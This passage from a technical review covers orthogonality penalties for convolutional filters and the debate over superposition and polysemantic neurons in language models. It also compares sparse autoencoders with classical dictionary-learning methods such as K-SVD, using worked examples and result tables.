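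For example, a layer might have a single filter, (0.707, 0.707), which slides along a signal one sample at a time. The kernel penalty is zero because the filter has norm 1 and there is no other filter for it to overlap with. Yet the layer multiplies a constant signal by 1.41 and turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, … into zeros. The layer does not preserve the norm of its input because neighboring copies of the filter have an inner product of 0.5.

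Wang and colleagues penalise these overlaps too. They compute the inner product of every pair of filters, including each filter with itself, at every shift where the two overlap. The target is 1 for a filter with its own unshifted copy and 0 for everything else, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences from the target. In the example, the inner products are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Kernel orthogonality constrains only the unshifted inner products. The two conditions are the same when the stride equals the filter's width, because shifted copies then don't overlap.

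In one layer of a ResNet-18, this penalty kept almost all singular values of the full convolution near 1, while kernel orthogonality only slowed their decline. The penalty increased training time by 9%, compared with 3% for kernel orthogonality.

*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) works out when a convolutional layer can be exactly orthogonal. If the image wraps around at its edges, orthogonal convolutions exist for 44,924 of the 49,152 layer designs the paper considers. A common exception is the ResNet skip connection that uses 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2 and doubles the number of channels.

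Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. With this padding, a stride of 1 and an output the same size as the input, an orthogonal layer can't use filters that span more than one pixel. Orthogonality requires all copies of a filter to have the same norm, but a copy at the image border loses the weights that fall outside. The norms can match only if those weights are zero, and applying this at every border leaves only the central weight. The layer can then mix channels at each pixel, but it can't compare neighboring pixels, which it would need to do to detect an edge.

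Approximate orthogonality is less restrictive. For images that wrap around, Achour and colleagues prove that a layer almost preserves length when the value of Wang and colleagues' penalty is small, whatever the size of the image. In their experiments on small image datasets, the strength of the penalty controlled a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality.

### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested several methods on ResNet-34, a network with 21.8 million parameters. They trained it on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data and set the strength of their own penalty to 0.01. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all five of its best guesses are wrong.

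| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.70% | 8.58% |
| Exact constraint on groups of filters | 26.88% | 8.89% |
| Kernel orthogonality | 26.68% | 8.43% |
| Spectral penalty | 26.10% | 8.32% |
| Convolutional orthogonality | 25.87% | 7.89% |

The best method reduced top-1 error by 0.83 points. With 50,000 validation images, each top-1 figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the gap of 0.23 between the last two methods is too small to rank them with confidence. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison.

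The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Bansal and colleagues report the same top-5 error of 8.32% for ResNet-34 with the spectral penalty, but 9.84% without a penalty. Their improvement was therefore 1.52 points, compared with 0.26 in the table. For the larger ResNet-50, it was only 0.15 points.

The gain from convolutional orthogonality also shrank in larger networks, from 2.8 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to 2.0 for ResNet-34 and 1.0 for ResNet-50. With the orthogonality penalty, an adversarial attack on ResNet-18 needed 46,000 queries instead of 27,000 to succeed on 90% of images. This fits the theory, because a length-preserving layer cannot amplify a small change to its input.

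### Larger and newer models

These image classifiers are small by current standards. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports a much larger test, on language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters trained on nearly 200 billion tokens. Requiring all rows of a weight matrix to be orthonormal is a severe restriction, since a square orthogonal matrix has just under half as many free parameters as an unrestricted one. The study therefore also tried looser constraints. It found a gain in the smallest model that faded as the models grew.

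Making the rows orthogonal gave no improvement over sphere optimisation, which controls the lengths of weight vectors but not the angles between them. This suggests that some of the benefit attributed to orthogonality may come from controlling the lengths.

Orthogonality has a role in training current language models, but mostly in the updates to the weights. The Muon optimiser makes each update to a weight matrix orthogonal before applying it. This does not make the weights orthogonal, because a sum of orthogonal matrices need not be orthogonal. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with columns (0, 1) and (1, 0) are orthogonal, but both columns of their sum are (1, 1).

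*Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with about 130 million parameters, a penalty on overlap between experts increased the overlap and did not improve predictions over five runs. The penalty treated each expert's input weights as one vector of about a million entries. Two random vectors of that length have a typical cosine of only 0.001, so there may have been little overlap to remove. Researchers have also applied penalties to the features of sparse autoencoders, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that these features do not become orthogonal on their own.

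### Comparing architectures without data

Overlap between filters can also serve to compare network designs before training. Murdock and Lucey (2020) propose this in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*. For a dictionary of n unit-length atoms with Gram matrix G, they define the averaged frame potential as

F² = (‖G‖² − n)/N

where N is the number of off-diagonal entries of G that are not zero. Subtracting n removes the ones on the diagonal, so F² is the average squared overlap between different atoms and can never exceed the squared coherence. For the pentagon from the section on classical methods, F² is 0.375, which is the square of the Welch bound and the lowest average possible for five atoms in a plane. The squared coherence is 0.654.

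Murdock and Lucey apply this measure to a whole network at once. They loosen the equations of multi-layer sparse coding into a joint problem that minimises

‖y − D₁x₁‖² + ‖x₁ − D₂x₂‖² + …

plus a sparsity penalty for each layer. This is a single sparse coding problem whose dictionary contains the weights of all layers as blocks, with blocks of zeros where layers are not connected. The lowest frame potential that any weights can reach then depends only on the design: the depth, the widths and the connections. Adding a layer adds dimensions as well as atoms, so a deeper network need not have more crowded atoms. Skip connections fill in some of the zero blocks, which gives the atoms more room to avoid each other.

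Murdock and Lucey compare designs by minimising each one's frame potential by gradient descent, without any images, and choose the design with the lowest minimum for a given number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, designs with a lower minimum tended to have a lower validation error. Residual networks had a lower minimum and a lower validation error than plain chains with the same number of parameters.

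This correlation has other possible explanations. Larger networks tend to have both a lower minimum and a lower error, and skip connections make deep networks easier to train. Some very large fully connected networks had high errors despite a low minimum, until Murdock and Lucey added the frame potential to the training objective. Also, only the best weights a design allows reach the minimum, and ordinary training may not come close to them.

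### Do better accuracy and stability make filters readable?

Improvements in accuracy and stability say little about readability, because most of these penalties cannot tell a readable set of filters from an unreadable mixture of them. Suppose we replace the filters W by the mixtures WR, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Then

(WR)ᵀ(WR) − I = Rᵀ(WᵀW − I)R

This matrix has the same sum of squares and the same singular values as WᵀW − I, so the squared-distance and spectral penalties do not change. The singular values of W, which determine how the layer stretches its inputs, also stay the same. If one filter detects fur and an orthogonal one detects wheels, their scaled sum and difference are also orthogonal, but each responds to both fur and wheels.

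*Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well individual units match labelled concepts and found that the interpretability of a representation depends on the axes used to read it.

Wang and colleagues used this method to test their ResNet-34, counting the channels whose active area matched the area of a labelled concept, such as a dog or a texture.

| Layer group | No penalty | Convolutional orthogonality |
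|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 6 | 6 |
| conv3 | 13 | 14 |
| conv4 | 47 | 57 |
| conv5 | 346 | 365 |

The total rose by 7%, from 412 to 442. This is a small gain, from one pair of networks. The criterion was lenient, since the shared area only had to be 4% of the two areas combined. The more orthogonal network was also more accurate, so the extra matches could come from better features rather than from orthogonality itself.

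### Filters that specialise by class

Near-orthogonal filters can also emerge without a penalty on overlap. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* assigned the filters of the last convolutional layer to classes. During some passes through the data, a gate let an image activate only the filters assigned to its class. All filters were available in the other passes and during testing.

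The version used to compare filters had a fixed assignment of filters to classes. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes had six filters of its own, and all classes shared another four. Filters for the same class remained correlated, but filters for different classes were nearly orthogonal, so the table of cosines between the filters' weights became roughly block-diagonal. The average correlation between the filters that different classes activated most was about half that in a normally trained network. AlexNet showed the same pattern.

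The gates explain this pattern. In the gated passes, they block a filter assigned to cars when the image shows a plane. To give similar results with and without the gates, the network has to keep that filter's response to planes low, which pushes its weights towards a right angle with the features of planes. Filters for planes have to respond strongly to those same features, so selectivity makes filters for different classes more orthogonal. It doesn't push filters for the same class apart, whereas an ordinary orthogonality penalty would.

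In a version with learned gates, deleting the filters specialised for planes left the network unable to recognise planes, but a normally trained network still recognised them after losing the 10% of filters that planes activated most. In a separate test, single specialised filters also located objects better than those in a normally trained network for most of the six animal classes.

Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.7% to 91.9%, but fell on ImageNet, from 69.8% to 67.8%. The method also needs class labels, which describe filters only coarsely. A filter that responds only to planes might be detecting wings, a fuselage or blue sky.

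## Can single neurons be interpreted, or are concepts spread over overlapping directions?

A model can have interpretable neurons and still represent concepts in overlapping directions. In 2023, researchers could explain very few of the neurons in language models. Studies from October and November 2026 suggest that most MLP neurons have one main role when they fire strongly. But a language model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so even if every neuron had its own clear meaning, the neurons would have to write to the stream in overlapping directions.

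### Concepts as atoms

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Shi and colleagues write it as

h ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + … + ρₙwₙ

where h is an activation vector with m entries, wⱼ is the direction of concept j, and ρⱼ measures how strongly the input has that property, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. This is the synthesis equation y = Dx from the first section, with the activations as the signal and the concepts as atoms.

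Interpretability researchers usually also assume that this dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, that the atoms are nearly orthogonal, and that only a few are active on any input. None of these assumptions follows from the hypothesis, which would also be true of a model with 100 orthogonal concepts in 1,000 dimensions.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents dogs by the direction (1, 0), cars by (0, 1) and boats by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to dogs and boats, and the second to cars and boats. No change of axes can give each concept its own neuron, because there are three concepts and only two neurons.

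Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. In the previous section, two orthogonal filters each responded to both fur and wheels, and a rotation would have separated the two concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with concepts represented nonlinearly. Shi and colleagues describe another cause in small models with a spare dimension for every feature, where random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron and a sparsity penalty or noise can keep them there.

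The remedy depends on why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the principal components of AlexNet's activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than its neurons. Principal components are orthogonal and never outnumber the neurons, so this result suggests that the neurons were a poor choice of axes but is not evidence of superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much a poor choice of axes and superposition each contribute in a trained network.

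### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension m, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A short argument gives a lower limit. Take N vectors whose entries are 1/√m or −1/√m, each sign chosen by a coin toss. The probability that two of them overlap by more than ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than N²exp(−mε²/2). If

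N ≤ exp(mε²/4)

this expected number is below 1, so at least one set of N vectors has no such pair.

| Dimensions | Directions that overlap by at most 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | at least 28,000 |
| 2,048 | at least 780 million |
| 4,096 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the dimension squares the number of directions, but halving the permitted overlap from 0.2 to 0.1 requires four times as many dimensions for the same guarantee.

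Storing directions is easier than reading them back when several are active. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/64. If k features are active with coefficients of 1, the others typically add an error of √k/64 to the inner product with any one direction, which is 0.06 for 16 active features and 0.31 for 400. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map has to read back every combination of k active features, the width it needs grows almost as fast as k², whereas the width needed for sparse optimisation grows roughly in proportion to k. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

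### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition when features are sparse. Their model compresses n feature values into m < n dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance.

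With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on S, the probability that a feature is zero. At S = 0, the model represents the two most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the other three. At S = 0.8, it represents four features as two opposite pairs. At S = 0.9, it represents all five and arranges them in a pentagon. The same pattern appeared with 20 features in five dimensions, where the less important features began to share dimensions first. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, which represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

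Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the model stores their difference, h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are 1, in which case h is 0 and both are lost. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always predicting 0 for the second gives an error of p. At p = 0.1, these errors are 0.02 and 0.1, so storing the difference is better. Without the ReLU, a linear readout of h explains at most half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

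The pentagon's cosines are again 0.309 and −0.809, and the ReLU and the bias together remove most of the interference. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the model outputs 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. But the bias distorts smaller values: 0.5 becomes 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0. If features 1 and 3 are both 1, the model outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which lies between them. Such mistakes are rare at S = 0.9, where two or more of the five features are active on only 8% of inputs. At S = 0.8, this rises to 26%.

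Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, but they defined the features in advance, made them sparse and rewarded the model for recovering all of them. They write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

The toy model also only stores features, whereas an MLP has to compute with them. Shi and colleagues review three studies of networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. In the first, the network reached a lower error than it could have by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. The second traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In the third, training on the squared error again produced a network that ignored half the inputs. Neurons handled overlapping sets of inputs only when the objective penalised large errors more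 heavily. With the fourth power of the error, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Whether neurons become polysemantic can therefore depend on the training objective as well as the number of features.

### The early evidence against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 article on the same network described a circuit in which a car detector in one layer appeared to spread into several dog neurons in the next. The article interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

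Early scores for language models were also low. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Results like these led many researchers to look for features in learned dictionaries instead.

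### Rereading InceptionV1

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 as an informal essay and working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped find the car-and-dog circuit, but argues in the essay that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. If the dog neurons were storing a car for later use, some later neuron should respond to that combination, but Cammarata found none and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

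Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on an MIT Technology Review article.

The retraining experiment provides more direct evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts rather than combinations of unrelated ones. For example, small versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, which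 larger versions divided among several neurons.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends step by step to related patterns during training. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

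### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, some with trillions of parameters.

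A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP, the activation is a product of two terms, so when the first is large and positive, the second determines the sign. A neuron can respond to one pattern with a positive activation and to another with a negative one, adding opposite vectors to the residual stream. Counting the poles separately makes sense, but it gives a higher percentage than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs can differ.

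The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools, units and criteria, so the difference between them does not measure progress. Cammarata notes that the 90% also depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but this figure covers only strong activations in small samples.

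The news report also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, because labelling each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. The 90% figure still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

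### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict what those neurons do. They first sorted each neuron's activations into groups, called modes, according to which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons were still polysemantic.

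AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, which had to pass several tests. In the detection test, another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Substituting these predictions for a deleted neuron's activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

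The detection result is weaker than it sounds because random text is easy to distinguish from text that makes a neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 in which the neuron doesn't fire for each one in which it does. A harder test would use passages on closely related topics. The simulation test is more informative because it measures the effect on the model, but it covers only high activations. The writing test goes beyond the texts the agents had seen, so it is the best evidence that the descriptions identify what makes the neurons fire.

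### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The experimenters used 300 pairs of sentences to score every neuron's influence on this choice and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then set the others to their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

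The main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages. Suppose the full model scores the correct form 4 points above the wrong one, and a model with all neurons at their averages scores them equally. If the circuit gives a difference of 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two, gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

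The size of a circuit depends on the method used to find it. Earlier studies built circuits from the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Using neuron activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With the usual scoring method, integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Another method, RelP, removed this difference. The autoencoder circuits could also include the autoencoder's entire reconstruction error as a single unit, which keeps their counts low.

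A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and recipes could belong to this circuit, because the test sentences contain no recipes. The study gives some evidence about what neurons represent in a second task, where the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

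### What neurons add to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November post from Anthropic's fellows programme, looks at neurons' outputs as well as what makes them fire. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to estimate which concepts a vector in the middle of a model represents.

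One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

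This figure counts cases rather than neurons, and it leaves out neurons that fire on unrelated inputs but have coherent outputs. It also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy values to the J-lens average, and they describe an improved version. The true share of mixed outputs could be higher, because a concept that contributes only weakly to an output vector could go unnoticed.

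Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each easy to interpret.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful. They chose neurons by their descriptions, their J-lens readouts and the passages that activate them most. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations also steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results show that the chosen neurons carry useful information, but they do not show how many neurons would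 work as well.

### What counts as one concept

The studies use different criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five in current research: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. The paper argues that only two conditions define a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

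The John neuron fails the first of the five criteria but appears to pass the fourth. We can explain why the model writes "John" without splitting the neuron, but a more detailed account of how the model recognises each person would have to separate the two cases.

Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. This is reasonable, but almost any two concepts could count as "related" if enough small steps connect them, like the steps from "iy" to "do it yourself". Watching the neuron during training, as Cammarata did, makes the explanation testable, because the intermediate stages have to appear in the right order. If the V-shape explanation is right, the cat-and-car neuron should also respond to V shapes in images without cats or cars. If it doesn't, the label "V shape" doesn't explain why the neuron responds to both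 cats and cars.

### Weak activations

A neuron's apparent meaning depends on whether one looks only at its strongest activations or also at weaker ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose that, among 1,000 tokens, its activation is near 10 on ten tokens about the Titanic, near 2 on ninety tokens about other voyages, and near 0 on the rest. The top 1% of tokens by activation are all about the Titanic, while the top 10% also include other voyages. Only the Titanic tokens exceed half the maximum activation. Cammarata prefers to take each neuron's own range into account instead of applying one threshold to all neurons.

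Testing a neuron only on its strong activations can also hide superposition. A concept of strength 1 gives a neuron an activation of 1 if the concept's direction lies along that neuron's axis, but only 0.1 if the direction is spread evenly over 100 neurons. A neuron's strongest activations therefore tend to come from the concepts most closely aligned with it, while concepts spread over many neurons appear mainly among its weak activations.

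Tigges and colleagues can argue that strong activations have most of the influence, since deleting the weaker ones raised the loss by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations for ordinary text. But the loss is an average, so a small increase could hide a large effect on rare inputs. In tests on other models, the number of neurons needed per token also rose with model size.

### The choice of text

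Another objection is that descriptions found and tested on ordinary documents may fail on other kinds of text. Testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability should help predict a model's behaviour in new situations, including harmful behaviour. The post proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to bypass safety training.

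Coherent examples from a single dataset can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the texts that most activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated trained neurons. Such patterns alone are therefore weak evidence that a neuron is more interpretable than a random direction.

The newer studies partly answer both objections. If an agent can use a description to write new text that activates a neuron, the description does more than summarise examples. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is closer to the use that testingthewaters has in mind. But neither result covers most of the proposed kinds of text.

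### Does a direction always stand for one concept?

If a concept is a direction, a longer vector in that direction should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two directions should mean that both concepts are present. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both predictions. Hewitt trained one steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task, but adding them together made it perform a third, unrelated task.

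Nonlinear layers make this possible. If t is the strength of the vector, then

ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

is positive only between t = 1 and t = 3. Later neurons can therefore respond to one range of strengths and ignore the rest.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors by gradient descent, so they may not resemble anything the model produces by itself. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined which directions are natural, and that vectors found this way steer better than the usual alternatives. The experiments show that the label of a direction or neuron may hold only for the strengths at which it has been tested. They do not show that a typical concept behaves as these vectors do, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

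### Which findings contradict superposition

The retrained InceptionV1 is the clearest evidence against superposition as the cause of mixed neurons. If the original network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have needed to mix them too. The small versions also used broader concepts, whereas superposition would have predicted unrelated concepts in the same neuron. However, the new architecture may represent fewer or different concepts, which would weaken the argument. The rereading of the car-and-dog circuit is even weaker evidence, because it removes one example of superposition without showing that superposition is absent elsewhere.

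The results for language models contradict only a strong version of the hypothesis, in which most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. If that version were true, fewer than the observed 90% of poles would have one main function, and mixed outputs would be much more common than the observed 1%. Both figures are compatible with a weaker version, in which important concepts get their own neurons and rarer ones share neurons. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues could form both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. Small circuits are compatible with either view, as are facts spread over related neurons.

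Interpretable neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, all writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the layers largely share one set of directions. If only one neuron in 20 added a concept of its own, the stream would still need about 23,000 directions, which cannot all be orthogonal. This count does not prove superposition in the stricter sense used by Shi and colleagues, who also require that a decoder can recover each concept from the stream.

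## Do sparse autoencoders find a better dictionary than classical algorithms?

The evidence so far does not show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a better dictionary than classical algorithms. An updated version of K-SVD matches SAEs on most standard tests with a small language model, although its atoms are harder to describe in words. Both methods assume that activations are sparse sums of atoms, so similar scores do not show that either has found the features a model uses. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can share fewer than half of their atoms.

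### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector y into a code x, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x = σ(W(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Dx + b

The columns of D are the atoms, usually scaled to length 1, and the rows of W are the encoder's filters. The vectors b and c are biases, and σ is a function that makes the code sparse. The first equation is an ordinary network layer, and the second is the synthesis equation with a bias. Unlike a classifier, an SAE learns to reconstruct its input, so the main objection to treating ordinary layers as dictionaries does not apply to it.

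There are two common choices for σ. With ReLU, training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

which is the lasso objective for non-negative codes. The atoms need a fixed length here, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. With TopK, the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the squared error alone, and the coefficients do not shrink as they do with the lasso.

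Some atoms die during training. If an atom's filter never produces a large enough value, the atom is never active, so it receives no gradient and stays unused. One remedy is to reset dead atoms. Every 1,000 training steps, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* resets each atom that was used for fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 activations, pointing it towards the reconstruction error of a poorly reconstructed activation. Another remedy is to add a loss that makes a group of dead atoms contribute to the reconstruction, so that they receive gradients again.

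Line by line, the two methods compare as follows.

| | K-SVD | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | y ≈ Dx | y ≈ Dx + b |
| Error | Squared | Squared |
| Sparsity | At most k atoms per signal | L1 penalty or TopK |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Usually non-negative |
| Coding a signal | Greedy search, one atom at a time | One matrix multiplication, then σ |
| Updating atoms | Best fit to the remainders, one atom at a time | Small gradient step for all active atoms and their filters |
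| Unused atoms | No remainders to fit | No gradient |

### The amortisation gap

K-SVD solves a separate coding problem for each signal, while an SAE learns one encoder for all signals, which statisticians call amortised inference. The resulting loss in code quality is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

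Suppose a dictionary has the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and a TopK encoder uses them as its filters, with k = 2 and no biases. For the signal (4, 3), the inner products are 4, 3 and 4.8, so the encoder keeps a and c and reconstructs the signal as 4a + 4.8c = (6.88, 3.84). Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks the same two atoms but reconstructs the signal exactly, because it refits their coefficients. Training can find better filters, but the encoder still cannot refit the coefficients for each signal.

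*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that some gap is unavoidable. A single linear layer followed by σ cannot recover every code if there are more atoms than dimensions and signals can contain any combination of up to k atoms, with k at least 2. This holds even when compressed sensing theory guarantees that the codes are recoverable.

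Three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why. Every signal has exactly one non-negative code with at most two atoms, which uses the atoms on either side of it. The first atom, (1, 0), is therefore needed for all signals within 120 degrees of it, a range of 240 degrees. A ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line, so it cannot cover that range. The correct coefficient for a signal (y₁, y₂) is

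ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3)

and a single linear layer cannot compute the absolute value |y₂|. An encoder with one hidden layer can, because |y₂| = ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(−y₂).

O'Neill and colleagues compared iterative sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three atoms active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the correlation between learned and true codes was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. The atoms that sparse coding learned were about 10% closer to the true atoms.

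The results on a real model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2, a small language model, using 16,896 atoms. A language model then described 500 atoms from each method, and a second copy of that model used the descriptions to predict where the atoms would be active.

| Method | Error | Active atoms | Dead atoms | Median description score |
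|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| SAE with a hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer reduced the error and improved the descriptions, but iterative coding did not make the atoms easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned their iterative method for data of this size, and they cannot yet explain the hidden layer's advantage.

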